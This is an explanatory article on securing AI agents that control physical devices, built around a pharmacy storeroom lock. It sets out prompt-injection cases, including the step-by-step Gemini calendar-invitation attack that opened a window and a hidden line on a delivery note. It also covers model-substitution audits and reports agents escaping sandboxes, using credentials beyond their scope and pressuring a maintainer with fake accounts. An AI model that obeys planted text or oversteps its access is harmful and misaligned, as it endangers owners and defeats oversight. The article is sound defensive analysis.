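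The perfect score mainly confirms that some simple code works. Each planted instruction changed something the mission specified, so catching it only required comparing a value with a list. The score doesn't measure how often attacks like the thief's would be rejected, because it counts only actions that violated the mission, and those attacks can stay within it.

In an early trial with Claude, the researchers left a condition out of the mission. They meant the robot to return to base only if a trusted sensor reported a low battery. The planner sent the robot back, and the gate allowed the action because it broke none of the rules the gate had been given. When the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

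The trials included only seven legitimate actions, too few to show that the gate rarely blocks real work. A gate that wrongly refused 35% of legitimate actions would still pass all seven about one time in twenty. The gate judged descriptions of actions, and no robot, real or simulated, moved during the trials. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to connect the gate to a simulator or to the control loop of ROS 2, where they could test long tasks, changes of plan and feedback from the motors.

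### Can the pharmacist sign the right mission?

A pharmacist in a hurry might sign a permission covering every door until closing time, and the locks would then enforce that permission. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for software agents, assumes that the person who writes the original permission can be trusted, and acknowledges that the system can't ensure that person chooses well. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reports that some attacks got past its checks on coding agents because a permission was broader than the job required, such as one covering a whole directory when the agent needed to write one file.

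The usual reply is to start with narrow permissions and let people widen them when the agent needs more. The system in *Authority Is Not a String* never widens a permission silently, but it can show the user what it refused and let the user decide whether to allow it. AuthGuard-R can also require a second signature for riskier actions, so the pharmacy might need two people to approve opening the controlled-drugs cabinet. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), each such approval works once and contains a hash of the exact action, target and parameters, so an approval for the storeroom can't be used to open the cabinet.

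*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) warns that actions that each satisfy the policy can together amount to a breach. For example, it is reasonable to silence the storeroom alarm for maintenance or to unlock the door for a delivery, but doing both at once could let a thief in without setting off the alarm. *Bounded Agents* lets the signed permission name forbidden combinations, and AuthGuard-R can make one action depend on the state another has left behind, but both methods require someone to think of the dangerous combination in advance.

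Translating ordinary language into rules can also go wrong. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this translation on their own. In their system, developed at Google, a model writes rules for each task using only the user's request and the tools' documentation, and a separate program checks every tool call against those rules. An attacker who plants text in an email or a web page can't influence the rules, because the model that writes them is never given that text.

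The team then assumed that an attacker had full control of the agent and looked for any sequence of calls that would carry out an attack without breaking the rules. The rules prevented 93% to 95% of the attacks in AgentDojo and 62% to 85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. The agents' success rate on legitimate work stayed within a few percentage points of their rate without restrictions. These are good results for rules that nobody had to write or check, but 15% to 38% of the attacks on the longer tasks were still possible, which is far too many for a device that controls the door to a drug store.

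AuthGuard-R has the operator confirm the fields, which should catch some mistakes. A pharmacist can see that the mission lists "dispensary" instead of "storeroom", but a missing badge condition is harder to notice because nothing on the screen is wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava recommend highlighting permissions that carry privacy or physical risks, but they don't report a test of how many errors operators catch.

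### Wrong rooms and faulty gates

The authorization gate compares a signed place with the robot's estimate of its own position. Suppose a delivery is authorized for Room 101, and the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot stands in Room 103. The gate compares the two places correctly but approves a delivery to the wrong room. A similar error can occur when the robot mistakes one medicine package for another. An attacker can also cause such errors. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes false GPS signals that corrupt a machine's position and false laser reflections that interfere with its detection of obstacles.

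Or proposes checking the evidence about the surroundings as well as the command. A cautious gate approves an action only if it is acceptable in every state consistent with the sensor readings. If the robot may be in either room, it doesn't hand over the package. Two independent sources, such as a position estimate and a code on the door frame, narrow the possibilities. The storeroom lock doesn't need to work out where it is, because the installer screwed it to the right door, but it still relies on the badge reader.

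The gate itself may contain a mistake. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who gets an unauthorized action past it must have forged a signature or found two missions with the same hash, both of which are infeasible with current cryptography. The proof assumes that the program compares actions with missions correctly and that two different commands never convert to the same standard form. Ordinary programming errors occur in these steps, so most of the practical risk has to be addressed by testing.

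A small program with fixed rules is much easier to test than a language model. *Delegation Without Trust* describes a checking program of about 160 lines, which one person could read in an afternoon. The installer still has to make sure that every command to the controller goes through this program. If the program crashes and the controller starts taking commands straight from the model, nothing enforces the signed mission.

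Strict checking also gives an attacker a way to cause delay. A false notice that the storeroom has flooded can lead the agent to cancel the delivery, and the lock can't prevent this because it receives no command to refuse. Tiffany and colleagues exclude this case from their guarantees for the same reason. The drugs stay safe, but the driver leaves without delivering the boxes. That failure is tolerable for most deliveries but serious for an urgent medicine.

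### Tasks nobody can list in advance

Signed missions, like tokens, are hard to apply to open-ended work, such as a week in a laboratory, because, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent's plan is often incomplete when it receives its authority.

Rules can allow for some of this. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, Sapien's rules can require the agent to read the list of transactions first, and then allow a payment only to a sender on that list, for the amount received. If the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list, Sapien leaves part of the rules blank and fills it in once the agent has fetched the list. A laboratory could sign for a range of temperatures and a set of approved reagents, and let the results determine which ones the agent uses.

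*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) compares this with how institutions delegate by approving rules instead of each decision. The agent acts freely within the rules, asks when it reaches their limits, and hands the matter to a person or gives up when an action falls outside them. More serious actions can require greater certainty that they fall within the rules. The laboratory's agent might adjust a stirrer on its own but have to ask before heating a solvent.

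Frequent questions would lead users back to approving without reading, and nobody has yet shown how many questions a long physical task would produce. *Authority Is Not a String* did not test long-running work, where it says rules may omit more of the necessary steps and users may face more approval requests. The AuthGuard-R trials didn't include such work either.

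## Do a valid permission and clean attestation rule out a hijacked agent?

A valid permission and clean attestation don't rule out a hijacked agent. An attacker can hijack an agent through the text it reads without touching its keys, token or software, so a lock that checks only those will accept the attacker's command. Few supporters of any of the three views would dispute this, but the views differ on how much harm a hijacked agent can do and whether the lock should prevent it.

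The driver drops off the pharmacy's delivery at 14:04, the door locks again, and the driver photographs the wholesaler's delivery note so that the agent can close the order. Somebody at the wholesaler has added a line to the note, in grey type too pale for the driver to notice, that tells any AI reading it to open the door again. The agent sends "unlock", when without that line it would have asked the lock whether the door was shut.

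| What the lock can check | Ordinary note | Note with the hidden line |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's certificate and signature | Valid | Valid |
| Token for the storeroom until 14:10 | Valid | Valid |
| Hashes of program, prompt, tools and model | Match | Match |
| Nonce | Fresh | Fresh |
| Command | "read status" | "unlock" |

Only the last row differs, and a plain token for the storeroom can permit both commands. The hashes still match because they don't cover the agent's conversation, which now includes the hidden line.

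Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, divides an agent into seven layers and states as a theorem that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the layers have separate trust boundaries by definition, but it describes the table well.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory, and the operating system let the compiler write files there so that it could record statistics about its use. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission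 to write there, the operating system let it write debugging output over the billing records, even though nobody had stolen a password or altered the compiler.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence to write in the directory. The compiler could not specify to the operating system which authority to use for a particular file.

The obvious fixes don't work well. The compiler could refuse every file name in the system directory, but some users had a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever another was added. Tymshare gave programs a way to choose between their two authorities, then found that some programs needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote down the rule for opening a file, it contained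 fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket. The user would hand the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of typing its name. A user with no right to change the billing file would have no ticket for it.

Prompt injection is an example of the same problem. The agent has the pharmacist's authority over the door, but it also reads text from people who have none. Whoever wrote the hidden line can therefore use the pharmacist's authority through the agent. Chu surveyed 116 papers and traced every attack in them on an agent's use of tools to one cause, which Chu calls "principal trust inversion".

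Hardy's remedy only partly carries over to agents. It would stop an agent from opening the dispensary because of a note, but the agent still needs a ticket for the storeroom to do its job. Hardy's compiler would also have kept one ticket of its own, for the statistics file. No user could have misused that ticket, because the programmers had fixed in code when the compiler would write to the file. In an agent, the model decides when to use the ticket, and a note it has read can influence that decision.

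### Calendar invitations that opened a window

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used this weakness to operate appliances in a home. They attacked the assistants that Google builds on its Gemini models, which can read a user's calendar and email and control devices through Google Home. The attacker needs only the victim's email address and an ordinary laptop. The attack on a window worked like this:

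1. The attacker sends a calendar invitation whose title contains instructions for the assistant.
2. The user asks Gemini about upcoming events. A calendar component fetches the titles and passes them to the main model.
3. The main model treats the title as an instruction to wait for the user's next routine reply.
4. The user types something like "thanks", and the main model has the Google Home component open the window.

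The same method turned on a boiler and the lights. Google had tried to prevent this kind of chain by stopping components from calling one another and keeping each component's working text private. But the calendar component still had to return its results, including the planted text, to the main model, which could call any component.

The researchers attacked only their own accounts and devices. The window received its command from Google's genuine assistant, acting for the owner's account with permissions the owner had granted. If the window had required attestation of the assistant's software, the evidence would have been clean.

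The study covers 14 attack scenarios, including deleting calendar events and streaming video of the user through Zoom. Nassi and colleagues rated each with a method adapted from a security standard for cars. They report that 73% of the threats are high or critical risk, though their itemised list puts ten of the fourteen, or 71%, in that range. They rated opening the window critical, and the attacks on the boiler and lights high.

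The likelihood score averages six ratings from 0 to 3, for factors such as equipment, expertise and preparation time. Most of the attacks score 2.5, which counts as "very likely", but the score doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. The study establishes that a stranger with modest skills could do this to a widely used product, though it doesn't establish how reliably the attack would work.

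Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a later statement for the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but said it had given the work high priority. It had added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. Google said it had validated these defences in internal testing before the paper appeared.

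The researchers also estimated that a set of defences they chose would lower the likelihood score from 2.5 to 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and the risk from opening the window from critical to medium. This is a forecast of how hard an attack would be, and nobody attacked the improved system to check it.

Some of these defences suit a personal assistant better than a courier's agent. One is to run the session twice, with and without the outside text, and ask the user to confirm if the results differ. A delivery note is supposed to change what the courier's agent does, so this check would ask for confirmation at nearly every delivery. The courier's agent also has no user present to give it.

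### Robots make some attacks harder

Attackers who want a robot to do harm have to make the model produce commands that the robot can execute. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, Karthick V B et al., 2026), a survey of such attacks, reports that tricks that work on chatbots often fail on robots because the resulting plans contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. This gives a lock little protection, because unlocking it takes a single command that its agent can already send.

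The survey also describes attacks from a study called BadRobot, in which a model could refuse a harmful request in words and still output the commands to carry it out. A guardrail for a physical device therefore has to inspect the commands themselves rather than rely on the conversation.

Even then, a device may not be able to tell from a command's wording whether it is harmful. Huang and colleagues point out that "move forward" is safe in an open space and catastrophic near a cliff or a person. Robot trials have yet to address this properly; in the AuthGuard-R trials, for example, no robot moved.

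### How often planted instructions succeed now

Most of the detailed figures are for Claude models because their developer, Anthropic, reports results separately for each setting in which an agent works. VentureBeat notes that other developers don't. The table combines VentureBeat's figures for Claude Opus 4.8 with those from its earlier article on Opus 4.6 and from two articles in The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The security firm Gray Swan ran the tests that bear its name.

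| Model and test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 (57.1% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% on one attempt (2.09% with safeguards) |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 5.5% within 15 |
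| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5, web browser | 0% across 129 scenarios |

Attackers also hijacked Opus 4.8 in the browser 31% of the time before Anthropic's safeguards were applied. The tests differ, so the best evidence of progress comes from one test that both models took, where the attackers' success rate fell from 5.5% with Opus 4.8 to 2.0% with Opus 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test it includes. But it also reports that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than the other models it compares, which matters if the attacker is the agent's own user. Cheap models are improving too. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive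 work and which a courier might well choose.

These are large improvements, and they weaken any argument that assumes agents will follow whatever they read. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. That claim is harder to assess, because a test with no successful attacks can't establish that the success rate has reached zero and will stay there. The 129 browser scenarios aren't a random sample of real attacks, since real attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Even if they were, zero successes would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 2.3%.

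### What a given rate means for a lock

A success rate of 2% does not mean that 2% of commands are bad. It applies only when the agent has read something planted. The expected number of hijacked commands is

N × f × p

where N is the number of commands, f is the share that follow an attempted injection, and p is the chance that an attempt succeeds. For a courier whose agent sends 10,000 unlock commands a month, the result is:

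| Chance of success (p) | One attack per 10,000 commands | One per 1,000 | One per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 31% | 0.31 | 3.1 | 31 |

With one attack per thousand commands and a 2% success rate, a door would open for an attacker about once every five months on average. That might be acceptable for a parcel room but is hard to justify for a store of controlled drugs. The system cards help estimate the success rate, p, while the attack frequency, f, depends on how many people want to rob pharmacies and know about this method.

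Repeated attempts raise the risk, but by less than they would if each attempt were independent. With an independent 4.7% chance per attempt on Opus 4.5, 99% of attackers would succeed within 100 attempts. The measured figure was 63%, apparently because some attacks succeed quickly while others keep failing. A courier therefore can't calculate a persistent thief's chance of success from the single-attempt rate alone.

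The averages also don't show that many failures could happen at once. A thief can rent the same model, test wordings in private until one works, and then put it on notes for hundreds of pharmacies. Nassi and colleagues similarly note that sending their invitations to more people costs almost nothing.

A more basic problem with using these rates for a lock is that they measure how often an agent follows a planted instruction it should have ignored. The thief's message in the dispatch system, "the driver is waiting at the storeroom", contains no instruction. It is the kind of information the agent is meant to act on. A model that scored 0% on every injection test could still open the door, because it would be doing its job with false information. To avoid this, the agent has to check the message against another source, such as the van's location.

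### Agents that overstep without an attacker

In several 2026 incidents, agents exceeded their limits even though nobody had planted anything malicious. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw and reached the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) later described three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations.

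Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic missed the fourth case when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts. It then scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Like the agent with the false message, these models acted on mistaken information about their situation.

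The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access when testing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. In its October account, the institute says the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but that no harm resulted.

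All these models were doing cybersecurity exercises, and the Claude models ran without the cyber safeguards of the public versions. A courier's agent has a much more routine task, so 9 in 43 is not an estimate of how often it would misbehave. Tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, which is meant to contain a model's actions, are a closer comparison. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

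This is a big drop in a few months. It is consistent with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), which describes that model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its given limits. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

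The greatest danger to a lock is an agent that uses credentials it wasn't given for the task. If the driver is late and the token expires at 14:10, an agent trying to finish the delivery might search the courier's old emails, find a code that the pharmacist once sent to another driver, and enter it through the lock's app. The lock would record a visit by somebody the pharmacist trusted, and the narrow token, though it worked as designed, would not have kept the agent out.

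Agents also make mistakes. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026) uses the hardest category of HomeBench, a benchmark of household commands, in its experiments. Tasks in this category involve several devices and mix valid instructions with invalid ones. The best model in the original benchmark completed 38% of them correctly. Newer models may do better, but a mistaken command to unlock a door has the same effect as one from a hijacked agent.

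### How far each view's reply goes

Supporters of the permission view reply that a hijacked agent can do only what its token allows. This is a good answer when the agent reads a note with an instruction to open the dispensary, because the token doesn't cover the dispensary. A token that permits only one opening also stops the agent from acting on the hidden line in the delivery note, because the driver has already used that opening.

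A thief who knows about the limit will go before the real driver. At 14:01 the agent receives the false message and opens the door, and the thief walks in. When the driver arrives at 14:04, the lock stays shut, and the driver complains to the pharmacist. The drugs may already be gone, but the limit is still useful because somebody discovers the theft within minutes, when it would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

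The reply also assumes that developers will accept narrow permissions. Home Assistant, a popular home automation program, has an interface that lets a language model control only the devices the owner has exposed. Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez chose a broader interface because this one excluded all administrative tasks and they wanted to give their agents more autonomy. That was reasonable for an experiment with a mixture of real and simulated devices, but a manufacturer in a hurry may make the same choice for a product.

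The lock could require proof of a guardrail as well as an approved agent. In coding, such safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, or by about 70%. Against 200 attempts on Opus 4.6, the reduction was only about a quarter. Jin and colleagues' Proof-of-Guardrail shows that a device could verify that a stated guardrail ran, but not that it made the right decision.

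A guardrail that reads the delivery note has a fair chance of spotting the hidden line, because an instruction to an AI looks odd on a delivery note. It is much less likely to spot the message about the driver, which looks exactly like the genuine ones. Checking the resulting command doesn't help either, because the agent sends "unlock the storeroom for delivery 4471" on every successful visit.

Supporters of the third view reply that the lock should check the command against the signed mission, whatever the agent has read. This prevents the dispensary opening and the second opening at any injection rate. It also stops the overstepping agent, provided the lock requires a signed mission for every remote command, including one that appears to come from the pharmacist's own account. If an old door code still works, the agent can bypass the mission check as it bypassed the token.

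A mission that lists only the door, the action and the time does no better than the token against the 14:01 command. A mission that also requires a courier's badge at the reader stops the thief, but only because of the badge check, which a lock that accepts ordinary tokens can also require. For a harmful command inside the permission, a second source of information about the doorway therefore matters more than the choice among the three views. Some harm would remain even with a badge reader, since it can't detect a harmful combination of permitted actions.

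### An experiment that would separate the views

Existing trials mostly test one defence against attacks it was built to stop. A fairer experiment would put the same agent in front of real locks with five different configurations:

1. a token for one door, ten minutes and one opening
2. the same token, plus an attested guardrail that reads the agent's inputs and commands
3. the same token, plus a rule in the lock that somebody must scan a courier's badge
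4. a signed mission with the same limits and the same badge condition
5. the signed mission with the guardrail as well

Comparing the first configuration with the third would show what the badge reader contributes, and comparing the third with the fourth would show what the signed mission adds. Without the third configuration, a good result for signed missions could be due to the badge reader alone.

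The attackers should know which defences they face and have a fixed number of attempts. Half of their goals should lie outside the permission and half inside it, and they should be able to plant false facts as well as instructions. The researchers would need at least one strong model and one cheap one to test the third view's prediction that the choice of model will matter little for commands outside the mission. They should also run thousands of legitimate deliveries, some with late drivers, swapped vans or forgotten badges, and count how often the door wrongly stays shut or someone has to phone the pharmacist.

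To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one attack in a thousand opens the door, the researchers would need about 3,000 independent attacks with no successes. A lock can cycle in seconds, so the physical testing would be cheap, and most of the money would go to skilled attackers.

If the third and fourth configurations let through equally few attacks, a pharmacy could keep its ordinary tokens and spend the money on a badge reader. If the fourth let through clearly fewer attacks, that would justify asking pharmacists to sign missions. If a strong model with a plain token almost never opened the door when it shouldn't, even when attackers fed it false facts, then the permission view would be right about storerooms, and the extra safeguards would be worth adding only for equipment where one wrong command can kill someone.

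## Can a device tell which AI model is behind a command?

The courier's agent runs on a server that the courier rents, but the model that chooses "unlock" usually runs on another company's computers. Attestation of the courier's server can cover the agent's program, its instructions and the address of the model service, but not the model's weights, which are on a machine that nobody has measured. Forough and colleagues warn that, for agents generally, protecting one component doesn't automatically protect the rest of the pipeline.

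The choice of model affects how easily a stranger can misuse the agent. In the simulated trials of *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, two of the five models never resisted a prompt injection that another resisted 93% of the time. The researchers also swapped an agent's approved model for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The swap succeeded in every trial because the substitute did the job. ATI's model check stopped the swap every time once the researchers turned it on.

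That check would give the pharmacy little assurance. It runs inside the same process as the agent, and OpenAI hosts GPT-3.5-Turbo, so it can compare only the name of the model the agent requests. An intruder who controls the courier's server can report the approved name and call a different model.

### How the wrong model gets there

The model company may run a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, give the example of a provider that sells access to a 405-billion-parameter Llama model but answers with a 70-billion-parameter one. A less obvious saving is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A quantized model needs less memory and usually behaves much like the original, though not identically.

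A provider can also replace a model with another version under the same name, or send requests to another variant when its servers are busy. The courier may have tested the March version and now be using the June one without knowing it.

Many customers also reach models through a relay, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to various model companies. A dishonest relay can charge for an expensive model but forward the request to a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without disclosing where they get it. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of them, and four have since closed.

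The team tested 24 endpoints (each a model offered by a service) at three of these resellers. Eleven failed an identity test based on the style of their answers, and another three deviated substantially from the official model. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a stylistic match with another model supports a claim of substitution but can't establish it, and that a drop in accuracy may have some other cause. Their figures also don't cover a courier that buys directly from a model company.

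Finally, someone may alter the model's weights by training it further. This is the most dangerous case for a lock, because the altered model can behave normally until it reads a particular phrase.

### Testing the answers

An auditor with no access to the provider's machines can still send questions and study the answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor collects answers to the same prompts from the suspect service and from a trusted copy of the model, then measures the distance between the two sets:

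MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the service, E is the average over pairs, and k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word). If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should be about as similar as answers from the same set, so the distance should be close to zero.

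The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for changes such as quantization and watermarking, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers per prompt. In the summer of 2024, the team applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. An auditor can also use the test to detect an unannounced version change by comparing a service's current answers with its earlier ones.

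Cai and colleagues then looked for ways to defeat such tests. When a provider used a quantized model for only one request in five, the test flagged it about as often as it would flag an honest provider. Other methods did worse. Classifiers that could tell model families apart with about 98% accuracy scored around 50% on quantized copies, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name doesn't work either, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one. A provider can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those.

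Newer tests are much cheaper. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an auditor asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so these frequencies serve as a fingerprint. The auditor asks five such questions 50 times each and compares the counts with a stored fingerprint. Across four models, the test reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, and creating the stored fingerprint had a one-off cost of between 6 and 96 cents.

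The main benchmark swapped whole models, including recent ones such as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Such swaps are easier to detect than quantization. Miao and colleagues also found that a changed system prompt or sampling setting can trigger an alarm even when the model is the right one. The fingerprint has to come from a source the auditor trusts, which for a closed model is the developer's own service. The test can therefore expose a dishonest relay, but not a developer that has used a cheaper model all along.

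### Why one command isn't enough

Suppose an auditor asks for a number from 1 to 10. The approved model picks 7 in 60% of its answers and a cheaper model picks it in 40%. The auditor wants to accuse an honest provider at most 5% of the time and catch a dishonest one 95% of the time. The number of answers needed is approximately

n = [1.645 × (√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is 0.6, p₁ is 0.4, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. This gives 65 answers. The auditor raises the alarm if fewer than 33 of them are 7.

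If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one request in five, 7 appears in 56% of the answers instead of 40%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 4, so the auditor needs about 1,650 answers.

With one answer, the auditor's best rule is to accept a 7 and reject anything else. This rule rejects the approved model 40% of the time and accepts the cheaper one just as often. A lock is in a worse position because it can't choose the question. It receives the word "unlock", which any competent model would produce for a genuine delivery. If the approved model sends it for 99 deliveries in 100 and the cheaper model for 98, the command is almost no evidence of which one sent it.

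The courier could run the audit instead and give the pharmacy the result. That result would be useful for choosing a supplier, but it describes a service over many requests rather than any single one. A relay that recognizes the audit questions can send them to the genuine model and send the 14:03 request to a different one.

### Evidence from inside the model

Along with the text, some providers return the probability the model assigned to each token. These probabilities depend closely on the model's weights, so an auditor with a copy of the model can compare them with the probabilities that copy produces. Cai and colleagues considered this the strongest software test, but the probabilities vary slightly with hardware and software, and many providers don't disclose them.

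*DiFR* (2025) describes a related check. The auditor asks the provider to always choose the most probable token, then runs the model and checks each choice. This requires a copy of the weights, so customers can't use it on closed models. A provider could also evade the check by running the promised model only for requests with that setting.

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) requires the provider to share a sample of the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while reading a prompt. A platform that both the customer and the provider use first trains a small network to turn the approved model's hidden states into a label that depends on the prompt and a secret. The customer knows the secret, but the provider receives only an encoded form of it. For each request, the provider returns about 4 kilobytes of processed hidden states. The customer computes the expected label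 and accepts the answer if the label produced from those hidden states is close enough.

If the check used no secret, a provider could calculate numbers that passed it 99.9% of the time without running any language model. A provider that sees enough prompts under one secret can still train an adapter to imitate the approved model, so the platform has to change the secret every 400 to 600 prompts.

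The check takes less than a hundredth of a second and is one of the few that work on a single answer. With Llama 3.1 70B as the approved model, it wrongly rejected 3.13% of that model's answers and accepted 0.81% of answers from a much smaller Llama model. Sun and colleagues recommend combining about 30 answers, which reduces both error rates to below one in 100,000. A courier that sends 10,000 unlock commands a month and checks each one separately would lock out about 313 drivers. The method also requires open weights, the full prompt and about 1.4 gigabytes of graphics memory on the customer's side, so the courier's server could run it but the lock could not.

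### Signed records of requests and answers

A courier that uses a relay may only want to know that the answer came from the company whose model it is paying for. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes that model services sign a record of each exchange. The agent's program adds a field to its request that asks for a record and includes a nonce. The service hashes the request and the complete answer, signs the two hashes together and attaches the signed record to the answer. The program then recomputes both hashes and checks the signature.

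If the model's developer signs the records, a relay can't pass off another company's answer as the developer's, because it doesn't have the developer's key. It also can't secretly request the developer's cheapest model, because the hashed request includes the model's name and would no longer match what the agent sent. Relays sometimes need to change a request for good reasons, such as adding a default setting, so the design lets a trusted relay sign a receipt for each change.

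Guan says the record doesn't prove which weights ran or that the signer is honest. If the developer switches to a quantized model at busy times, every signature is still valid. The prototype has run only in a local test with simulated services. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) found in September that Anthropic and Google already sign parts of a model's intermediate reasoning. These signatures let each company recognize its own output but don't prove its origin to outsiders.

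To check such a record, the lock would need the agent's whole request, including the dispatch messages. A simpler design would have the agent's program refuse unsigned answers and the lock require attestation of that program.

### Attesting the model company's server

To find out which weights ran, the pharmacy needs evidence from the machine that ran them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes how this works when the server software is public and the weights are secret. The software runs in a protected virtual machine with a protected graphics processor, as in Omega. The hardware measures the server software, which then hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash in the signed evidence. A verifier can rely on the hash because it has checked the program that computed the hash.

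This evidence shows what the server loaded, but each answer still has to be linked to it. *KNOX* (2026) hashes the weights once per run and the input and output of every call, so nobody can swap the model between calls unnoticed. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) also includes the system prompt and any adapter. An unlock command could then come with evidence that a model with a given hash produced it in response to a given request.

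Protection slows the server modestly. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an H100 with and without protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, protection reduced the server's total output by 2.9%. With a single request, it reduced output by 15.4% and delayed the first token by 6 milliseconds.

Availability is the bigger obstacle. When Ansari reviewed Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none offered attested inference through its ordinary model service, though the hardware for it was already on sale. That may change soon. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, November 2026) lists a Microsoft service that runs models in protected hardware and similar efforts under way at OpenAI and Anthropic. These projects aim mainly to keep customers' prompts private, and a company could do so without publishing a hash for each model.

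The pharmacy would also have to trust the chip maker, and attackers with physical access to a server have broken such protections.

### Proving the computation

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust the hardware. The model company publishes a commitment, a short value that binds the company to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights, applied to this input, give this output. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that checking such a proof typically takes much less computation than running the model again. In *NanoZK* (2026), the company proves each layer of the model separately and links the layers with hashes, so many computers can share the work.

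Producing the proof takes a long time. The newest figures come from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (September 2026) and *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026). The older figures are for zkLLM, a 2024 system that later papers use for comparison.

| Proof system or study | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion | 803 seconds |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 16 tokens | 104 seconds |
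| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Large, 16 tokens | 526 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 0.125 billion, 512 tokens | 15.7 seconds |
| *zkLLMPoT* | 13 billion, 512 tokens | 130.6 seconds |

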